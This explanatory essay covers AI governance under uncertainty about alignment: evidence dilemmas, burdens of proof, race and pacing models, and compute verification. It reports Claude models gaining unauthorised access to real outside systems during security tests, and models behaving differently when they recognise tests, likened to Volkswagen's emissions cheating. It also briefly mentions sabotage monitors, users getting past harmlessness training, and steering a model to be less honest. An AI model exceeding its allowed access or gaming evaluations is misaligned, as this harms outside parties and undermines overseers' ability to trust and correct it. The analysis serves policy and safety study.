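In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but worried that the model's awareness of tests had weakened Anthropic's assessment. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have that evidence.

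A clean record also depends on how carefully people have looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a January case involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It discovered that case only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The January case happened in a test and not in public use, so it does not contradict METR's statement in March, but neither METR nor the public could have known about it then.

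In May, METR (2026) reviewed a separate argument by Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had drawn too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and the lack of any reports of such automation. An expert reviewer can use outside evidence to make up for a weak argument, but a regulator who must approve or reject the argument a company submits may have less freedom to do so.

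### Why experts disagree about the same evidence

More access does not necessarily settle the matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence omitted from the public version had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement was about capability and speed, which should be easier to judge than what a model would do if nobody were watching.

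Other experts could not easily check who was right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore makes alignment harder to judge from outside, as well as leaving less time to work on it.

Anthropic's four security incidents can also be interpreted in different ways. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a complaint about the letter by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Anthropic later walked the letter back,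 and Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. The mistake explains how Claude reached real systems, but not whether a well-aligned model should have noticed they were real and stopped. People who expect different things of an aligned model will answer that question differently.

How people interpret a test result also depends on what they believed before the test. Suppose two experts accept all the numbers for the better audit in the example but disagree about how common misalignment is. One starts with a 2% chance that a system is misaligned, and the other with 50%. After the system passes, the first puts the chance at about 0.5% and the second at 18%, and both have reasoned correctly. A legislator who asks them whether the system is safe will get two answers, and can find a qualified expert to support either policy.

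### The evidence dilemma and the burden of proof

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes the resulting choice as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early and limited evidence, they may impose costly rules that prove unnecessary. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave the public unprotected when the danger arrives. With misalignment, the conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. If Gan is right that a late pause can be worse than none, waiting can also use up the period when a slowdown would do the most good.

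When evidence is this ambiguous, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. Take the weaker audit from the example, which catches 40% of misaligned systems. If the government must show that a system is more likely than not to be misaligned, it can't stop any system, because even one that failed the audit has only a 50% chance of being misaligned. If the developer must show that the chance is below 5%, no system gets through, even one that passed.

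Anthropic's own proposals show how much this choice matters. In June 2026, the company wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company also proposed fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, rising with repeated violations. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

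The requirement that a catastrophe be "imminent" makes it especially hard to act on misalignment. A government might show that a model recognises tests, that its good behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants, and that its developer's monitoring is weak. A court could accept all of this and still find no imminent catastrophe, because nobody can say when the model would misbehave or what it would do. An attack already under way would meet the standard, but by then there might be no time for a hearing.

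Calvin objected that the bill seemed to create "an enormously high bar" for blocking an AI company's systems. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, the bill it was based on, and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better too. The company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

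There is a reasonable case for requiring strong evidence before blocking a model. With the better audit, a third of the systems that fail are aligned, so blocking every system that fails would keep useful products from the public. An official who could block a model on suspicion alone could also use that power to punish a company for its politics. Anthropic, which has clashed with the Pentagon, has more reason than most to worry about this. But a court can guard against such abuse without demanding proof of an imminent catastrophe, for example by allowing a short halt on weaker evidence and requiring stronger evidence for a longer one.

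### What other industries do about uncertainty

Governments regulate many dangerous products without being certain they are safe. Drug law often puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. If Kelsey had needed to prove an imminent danger, the drug would probably have gone on sale.

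Operators of complicated machinery often have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil platform after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong, explain how it will prevent or contain each accident, and give evidence that these measures work. An inspector can then challenge a particular step in the argument instead of judging safety as a whole.

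This approach could work for AI even though nobody can measure alignment directly. A developer could argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would contain a misaligned system, or that the system is aligned. Evidence is easiest to gather for the first two. An inspector can check whether a training system has internet access, or hire people to try to defeat the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues already accept the first argument for the models they reviewed. For more capable systems, the developer would have to rely more on safeguards or alignment, and a regulator could refuse permission if the evidence for those was poor.

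The comparison with oil platforms fails when a system can respond to the inspection, because a platform corrodes at the same rate whether or not an inspector is aboard. A closer parallel is Volkswagen, which installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015.

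Regulators could likewise monitor AI systems in everyday use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software deliberately, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible, whereas a model can learn to behave differently under test without any engineer intending it. The cars also did harm gradually, which left time to measure it and recall them. Monitoring in everyday use would work well for frequent, minor misbehaviour, but badly for a system that misbehaves once, when the stakes are highest.

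Liability, the duty to pay for harm, lets a government leave the details of safety to the people who know the product best. It could help with the hazard externality, since a lab that had to pay for the damage it caused others would have more reason to slow down. It works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for and a court can trace to it, such as a break-in at another firm. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and the courts might no longer be working to order payment. To influence how companies handle that risk, a government would have to charge them for it before any harm occurred, which again requires an estimate of the risk.

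Engineers allow for uncertainty by leaving a safety margin. An airliner's structure must normally withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers can set that margin because they can measure loads and test a wing until it breaks. Alignment cannot be measured this way, but capability can serve as a rough substitute. A regulator could stop developers well short of the capability at which a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, and let them go further as the evidence of alignment improves.

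The worse the measurements are, the wider this margin has to be. A developer that must stay far below the danger level gives up more performance, so poor measurement raises the alignment tax even for a perfectly aligned system. Dafoe's hard view, on which safety more than doubles the cost of a system, could therefore be right simply because nobody can tell which systems are safe. A government that asked its own companies to pay that much would want to know that foreign developers were paying it too.

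## When rivals can slow down together

The heads of two competing AI companies have said they would rather slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei also preferred that, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

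The economists Fudenberg and Koh have worked out when self-interested firms will hold back just because they can watch and respond to each other, without a government forcing them to. They suggest their results may also apply to countries.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two AI firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, as alignment researchers and institutions make progress. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. If both firms are at the threshold, they can therefore stay safe by pacing, which means advancing at speed g.

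A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but the firms avoid the danger. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard has the same value, λ, everywhere above the threshold. With a discount rate of r, and counting in multiples of current yearly profit, the two futures are worth

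pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, and the left side is the hazard they avoid.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5. The cut-off is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If g rises to 0.8, the firms give up less growth by pacing, and the cut-off falls to 0.04. With a hazard of 0.15, a discount rate of 0.3 and g back at 0.5, pacing is worth five years of current profit and racing is worth four. Racing firms would also face a 78% chance of catastrophe within ten years.

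### Why both pacing and racing can last

If a firm abandons pacing and its rival sees this immediately and speeds up too, neither gets ahead, and each ends up with a future worth four years of profit instead of five. The threat of this outcome is enough to keep both firms from racing.

Unfortunately, racing can sustain itself in the same way. If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down from a tie puts the firm behind without making anyone safer, because the rival's system is still above the threshold.

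Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and exactly on the threshold. If it slows to speed g for a short time, it avoids a hazard of λ and gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. When λ is larger than (1 − g)α, the firm does better by slowing down than by racing, even if its rival never slows down. With g at 0.5, this second cut-off is 0.25, so the model has three regions.

| What can last | Hazard when g = 0.5 | Hazard when g = 0.8 |
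|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 0.10 | Below 0.04 |
| Either racing or pacing | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Pacing only | Above 0.25 | Above 0.10 |

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing but may still race because each expects the other to. A credible public promise to pace could help here, but in the top row, firms would have reason to break it.

Faster alignment research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms can advance faster without moving past the threshold. At a hazard of 0.08, only racing can last when g is 0.5, but either racing or pacing can last when g is 0.8. When g is 0.9, the second cut-off falls to 0.05, so racing can no longer last at that hazard.

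That last result depends on the danger appearing all at once when a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard grows gradually with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety research becomes. When g is close to 1, racing firms' distance above the threshold grows so slowly that serious danger is a long way off. With the other numbers unchanged, racing remains an equilibrium whenever a year of full-speed progress above the threshold adds no more than 0.05 to the hazard. Faster safety research makes a better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee that the firms choose it. Research that instead makes systems above the threshold less dangerous lowers λ, which can push firms back towards racing.

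### What the firms' bargain leaves out

In these examples, both firms start at the threshold. If their systems are already above it, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and the existing systems stay dangerous during the pause. At a hazard of 0.15, with g at 0.5, each firm prefers pausing to racing only if the pause will last less than about a year. In Gan's model, too, a late pause is unattractive because it prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

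An arrangement that suits both firms may not suit anyone else. In the same example, the firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to race above the threshold. Each accepts some danger during the other's turn because its own turn will be so profitable. The public would bear the same danger without the profits. But firms that also cared about the public's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

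Both firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers have no reliable way to measure alignment, so they may disagree about whether a system has crossed the threshold. One company could believe it was pacing, while its rival thought it was racing and might speed up in response. A real agreement would have to use something easier to observe, such as a limit on computing power or a schedule for new models, even if it only roughly matched the true threshold.

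### Hidden capabilities

A company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a new capability becomes visible only after a fixed delay, when the firm releases it. A firm can race in secret during the delay. By the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot take away.

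How long a delay the firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous racing is. With α, β, r and g as before, the formulas give these limits:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | About 8 months |
| 0.15 | About 1.8 years |
| Above 0.25 | Any length |

When the danger is greater, firms can tolerate more secrecy, because a firm that cheats has more to fear from the race that follows. The limits depend on the assumed growth and discount rates, so they can't be used to judge how long a real company may safely keep a model private. But they show why it matters to reveal internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator who follows the research from inside the company could shorten the delay.

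This version of the model assumes that unreleased systems cannot cause a catastrophe, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that real ones can do harm during testing. In that case, a secret race would endanger the rival before the rival knew about it.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, assumes that each firm advances at full speed until it stops permanently. The danger in this model comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

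If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will eventually stop if the danger grows large enough compared with the gain in profit. Competition still makes them go further than they otherwise would. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows steadily. If the two firms always split the market evenly, they continue for one unit of time and stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, they may continue for up to 3.5 units, when the hazard is 0.8.

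If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first earns less as its unaware rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues until the rival stops too. If the average delay is too long, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until catastrophe becomes an equilibrium. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, this happens once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. The firms will stop first despite such a long delay only because the race is extremely dangerous, with catastrophe arriving after one unit on average. With an average delay of 15 units, the news has about a 6% chance of arriving before catastrophe, and even that small chance is enough to justify stopping first.

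A firm may also doubt that its rival is rational, since some rivals might never stop, whatever they learn. Suppose the average delay in the same example is two units. If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, a firm has reason to stop first if its rival seems likely to keep racing, so rational firms usually avoid catastrophe. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

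Firms need little trust here because the alternative is so terrible. If the hazard falls from 1 to 0.6, rational firms race to catastrophe unless each thinks its rival is more than about 38% likely to be rational. Firms can therefore need more trust to avoid a moderately dangerous race than an extremely dangerous one.

### Why better information can first hurt and then help

Transparency makes it easier for a firm to stop after its rival does, but it can make it harder for both to stop at once. Rational firms might agree to stop on the same date, without waiting for proof. Each is then tempted to continue a little longer, until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster news strengthens this temptation because it shortens the wait.

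One firm might instead stop first and hope its rival follows. This is safer when news travels faster, because a rational rival will learn of the stop sooner and spend less time pulling ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate both effects with a firm that thinks its rival has only about an 8% chance of being rational. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, stopping together on an agreed date can work. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting for confirmation is too tempting, but stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. Below 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

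A half-built monitoring system could therefore be worse than none, but in this example that happens only when the chance of a rational rival is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never removes the chance of stopping. Below about 5%, even instant news doesn't prevent a race. The risk is a good reason to build monitoring quickly and well, but only a weak reason to avoid building it.

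These results seem to conflict with the 2016 race model, in which teams that know each other's capabilities usually take more risks. But teams in that model act only once. A runner-up that knows its rivals' capabilities can work out how much safety to sacrifice to win, and nobody can respond afterwards. When firms can respond, a firm that expects its rival to notice it speeding up has a reason not to.

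A published test score shows a lagging company how far behind it is, and also shows whether a rival has accelerated. If companies have no prospect of restraint, publishing the score mostly intensifies the race, but once they have agreed on a pace, secrecy is more dangerous than disclosure. An inspector could report whether each company is keeping to that pace without publishing how capable its models are, which might provide the useful information without much of the harmful kind.

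### What an outsider can see

Countries often agree to limit only the activities they can check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. Countries negotiating an AI agreement would also find some activities easy to observe and others hard.

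Chips and electricity are the easiest to watch. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so a government can try to track the chips from the factory. A large data centre uses as much power as a city, and satellites can photograph the buildings or detect their heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements and groups their measures, such as satellite surveillance, by the problem each addresses. One of its sources lists up to a hundred separate policies.

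Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording identifying traces of all the data that enters and leaves a group of connected computers. The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, which matters when each might suspect the other of tampering. The records would provide evidence of how a developer used its chips, but inspectors would still have to establish that the records were accurate and that the agreement allowed the work.

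Much of the other equipment does not exist yet in a form a treaty could rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes several international proposals for depending on such unready tools, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Counting chips is possible now, but checking every use of them is still a research project.

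Algorithms and unreleased models are the hardest to detect. A researcher can remember a better training method or email it, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy. Neither gives off heat until someone runs it. A government can test a model after its release, but by then one side may already have gained a lasting lead in a secret race.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check limits on the research itself, starting from a draft agreement that would monitor some kinds of research and ban others. Inspectors could monitor the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Because few people can currently advance the frontier, inspectors could also watch where those people work and interview them. Watching people may become less useful, because AI is likely to automate much of the research. Automated researchers would still need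 chips, so monitoring computing power would become more important.

### The limits of a compute threshold

A simple treaty might ban any training run that uses more than a fixed number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals, some of which set such a threshold, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The weakness of this approach is that computing power is only one source of progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* names data and algorithms as the other main ones, and better algorithms let developers do more with each operation. Suppose they cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of five each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. The treaty would have to lower its threshold at the same rate, and it would cover more small developers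 each time.

Outsiders may also misjudge whether a model exceeds the threshold if they have to estimate how much computing power its developer used. A rival government that relied on a poor estimate might wrongly accuse a company of breaking a limit.

A limit on a country's total supply of chips would avoid some of these problems. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a country with few chips can test few ideas. The limit would slow research without requiring inspectors to know how many operations were used to train each model, though better algorithms would gradually weaken it too.

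### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between a leading country and a follower that might cheat. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter a secret advance, and each country will accept it only if the burden on that country is no greater than its gain from cooperating.

Monitoring becomes harder during the pause if both countries keep adding computing power. The leader's permitted capability stays fixed, while a secret project in the other country can use more chips each month. The project would therefore need less and less time to catch up, leaving less time to detect it and respond. In Gan's calibration, cooperation can be sustained until month 25.5 if the two countries do matching, verified safety research, and until month 31.8 with monitoring at half the cost.

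These dates are not forecasts, because the true cost of monitoring is unknown. But roughly two years is about as much extra time as Amodei hoped to gain for alignment research. A limit on new chips could extend the pause by addressing the reason it ends.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold further talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the plan in almost the same words, except that the White House called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

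The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced chips to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

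None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack, and it could help each side judge how dangerous its systems are. But it doesn't reveal whether the other side is accelerating, and pacing depends on knowing that.

The part of the talks about testing may matter more for pacing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Governments that test models the same way would be more likely to agree on which ones are dangerous.

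### Whether they could agree to slow down

When American company leaders called for a slowdown in September, Beijing described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's essay had itself warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. A government that reads that warning alongside a proposal to slow down may well suspect that the proposal is meant to preserve America's lead.

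China did not reject all restraint. At the Washington summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Chinese officials might respond differently to a plan that both governments drafted and that restrained both equally.

American officials cite China as their reason for continuing. TechRadar quotes Trump as saying that the United States leads China on AI and "I want to keep it that way". When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President Vance said he did not know, because if the United States paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Verification is supposed to answer that question. Trump's objection is harder to meet, because he wants to stay ahead even if China can be trusted.

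*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a pacing equilibrium in which the leading firm holds back while a firm that is behind races until it catches up. This would be uncomfortable for a country in the lead, and few American politicians would accept such a bargain with China. But Gan argues that a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower makes part of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries and has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes. An agreement could also slow both countries and leave the gap roughly the same, though China would have less reason to sign it.

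John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that China and the United States both have "enormous incentives to keep moving". He doubted that limits adopted by single companies or countries could hold unless the two powers and the major laboratories negotiated together. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals began to discuss limits once the danger became serious enough.

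Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful after the September summit. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he said that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He was commenting on relations between the two countries in general, so his remark is stronger evidence that they will keep talking than that they will limit AI.

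For now, the largest obstacle is probably that the two governments see too little danger. In the example with a cut-off of 0.10, a government that believes the hazard is 0.05 has no reason to pace, even with perfect inspections. A serious accident could change its estimate overnight. Training inspectors and developing trustworthy monitoring equipment would take longer, so governments that began only after an accident would have no way to check an agreement during the months when they most wanted one.

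## How progress on alignment can make governance harder

Alignment research can make a government less worried about AI before researchers have removed the danger, which gives the government less reason to slow down. It can also make AI more useful to whoever owns it. Progress on alignment may therefore encourage rivals to race and give the winner more power over everyone else. How far this offsets the benefits depends on how complete the progress is and on what developers would have done without it.

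### Risk compensation

People sometimes take more risks when they feel safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety features such as seat belts by driving more recklessly, cancelling out the benefit. Most later studies found a much smaller effect, and seat belts have saved many lives.

The effect could be much larger in a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states, one of which starts ahead, competing to be the first to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build, and the leader can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits may eventually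 master the technology and use it without risk, unless its rival wins first.

Suppose that losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and that the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time the leader uses it. With the other numbers from Stafford and colleagues' example, and assuming the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, the model gives these results:

| Chance of disaster per use of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
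|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the follower catches up, both use a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version. If the follower catches up, both use their most powerful one | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version immediately | 17% |
| 6% | Both use their most powerful version immediately | 6% |

If researchers cut the danger of the most powerful version from 22% to 16%, the chance of a disaster would more than quadruple, because the states would stop waiting. Even if researchers cut that danger to 6%, the race would still be more dangerous than it was at 22%.

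The result reverses when the states are bitter enemies. If losing is 60% as bad as a disaster, both states already use their most powerful version when its risk is 22%. Neither can respond to a lower risk by switching to a more powerful version, so cutting the risk to 16% reduces the chance that the race ends in disaster from 24% to 17%. Risk compensation is therefore a problem mainly when fear of an accident is still restraining at least one state.

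Stafford and colleagues use fully autonomous weapons as an example. Major militaries had held back from using them, partly because a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade a government that the weapons were safe enough, even if the remaining risk was large. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result with a rival power until the result substantially reduces the danger. Researchers could also work on making a weaker version of the technology safer, which would give states a better alternative to the most powerful one.

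Withholding safety research is risky because a rival that lacks it may have an accident that harms everyone. In the model, both states also know exactly how dangerous each version is. In practice, a new alignment method may look more effective than it is, and a developer who trusts it would take more risk while gaining very little safety.

OpenAI's recent pause shows how hard it is to tell risk compensation from sensible policy. The company resumed training its most capable models after 11 days and now relies on stronger containment to make that training safe. Most safety rules are meant to let a developer go ahead once it has better safeguards, but they fail when those safeguards are less effective than the developer believes.

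The kind of alignment research matters too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research that raises the safety threshold faster favours pacing, while research that only lowers the hazard above the threshold can remove the firms' reason to pace. A method that reliably aligns every system up to a certain level of ability raises the threshold, while a monitor that catches most sabotage attempts lowers the hazard of using a misaligned system. Most methods in use today seem closer to the monitor, because they make misbehaviour rarer but do not let anyone certify that it is gone.

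### When alignment improves the product

Some alignment methods also make AI more capable in practice, which speeds up the race directly. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers helped develop to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

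Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that came out of alignment research, was very good for business. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. Later that year the company used the method in ChatGPT, whose success brought new competitors and a lot of money into the field. Companies badly wanted models that follow instructions and would probably have found something similar anyway, but it is hard to argue that this research slowed them down.

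This complicates the hope for a negative alignment tax. Developers have no reason to skip an alignment method that improves their product, but such a method may also bring AGI closer. If it shortens the transition by three months, the lost safety research makes the final systems about 29% more dangerous in Gan's main case, so the method would have to remove at least 23% of their danger to break even. A method that prevents deception could easily do that, but one that mostly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use probably would not.

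### A larger prize for the winner

A team gains little by winning the race to build a system it can't control. As alignment improves, the winner can expect to control what it has built, and the loser can expect to live with a rival with an obedient and very powerful system. The 2016 race model represents this as a higher value of *e*, the enmity term, which leads every team to choose less safety.

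An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect an agreement between two countries. Suppose each country values having an obedient AGI at 100, a world without AGI at 50, living under a rival's obedient AGI at 20, and a disaster at 0. Let *p* be the chance that the first AGI obeys its builder.

If neither country builds AGI, each gets 50. If one builds it secretly while the other keeps its promise, the country that cheats can expect 100*p*. If both race and have an equal chance of winning, each can expect 60*p*, the average of 100*p* and 20*p*.

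| Chance that the AGI obeys | What the countries want |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Neither gains by breaking an agreement |
| 50% to 83% | Both prefer an agreement to a race, but each would gain by cheating in secret |
| Above 83% | Both would rather race than agree |

At first, the agreement needs little policing, since a country that cheated would probably destroy itself. As alignment improves, the countries need inspections good enough to deter cheating. Eventually they no longer want an agreement, even though a race could still have almost a 17% chance of ending in disaster. Other countries would share that risk with no chance of winning. A low *p* doesn't guarantee that the countries will avoid a race either, because a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too.

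More detailed models support the general point. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. In Stafford and colleagues' model, higher enmity never makes a race safer, and it can push a country that is behind into using a technology it barely understands if doing so gives it a reasonable chance of winning.

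Alignment does not have to raise the stakes in this way. A rival would have less to fear from a system built to respect other countries' interests, especially if the rival could check that it did. But checking this would require a reliable measure of alignment, which nobody has yet, and the winner would have to give up some of its advantage.

The effect of alignment progress also depends on what governments already believe. A leader who thinks of AI as an ordinary tool already assumes it will obey, so further progress on alignment doesn't make winning the race to AGI more attractive to him. Evidence of misalignment might make him less eager to win. Warnings about how powerful AGI will be can make him more eager if they leave out how hard it is to control. A minister who hears only that a new system could disable an enemy's defences within hours may conclude that his country should build it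 first.

### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Obedient AI can also cause trouble without a race. *Misalignment or misuse?*, by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, considers an AGI capable of overpowering humanity. A misaligned system may try to do so, because power is useful for almost any goal, but if the system is aligned, the people it obeys could use it to overpower everyone else. The paper calls this the AGI alignment dilemma and adds that "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

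Some philosophers have tried to prove from the definition of alignment that aligned AI can be misused. They argue that a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want, so it will do terrible things if they want terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't accept this as a proof, because the conclusion depends on whose goals the system serves. If it served the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would have no victims.

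Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power, yet too unreliable to carry out a dictator's plans over several years. But a system might also obey well enough to help with one terrible attack and still be likely to turn on its makers later.

An AI system may be aligned only with the goals its owner has today, or it may keep following the owner as those goals change. The first kind is less useful to a plotter who has to keep revising the plan, but it may become misaligned when its owner's goals change. For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff between the risks of misalignment and misuse, which may be mild or severe depending on the alignment method and on who can use it.

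Some researchers think learning from human feedback probably raises the risk of misuse. Developers use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but a helpful, honest model is more useful to poisoners as well as chemists. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method, in which an AI provides the feedback in place of people, could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

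Representation engineering raises the same concern. Researchers identify the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that activity to change how the model behaves. The technique works equally well for making a model less honest.

The danger depends on who has access to the model. Any user can try to talk a model out of its refusals, but retraining it requires permission to adjust it, and changing its internal activity usually requires a copy of it. A company's designers have all this access, as does anyone who steals the model or downloads it after the company publishes it. A government could also force the designers to make the changes.

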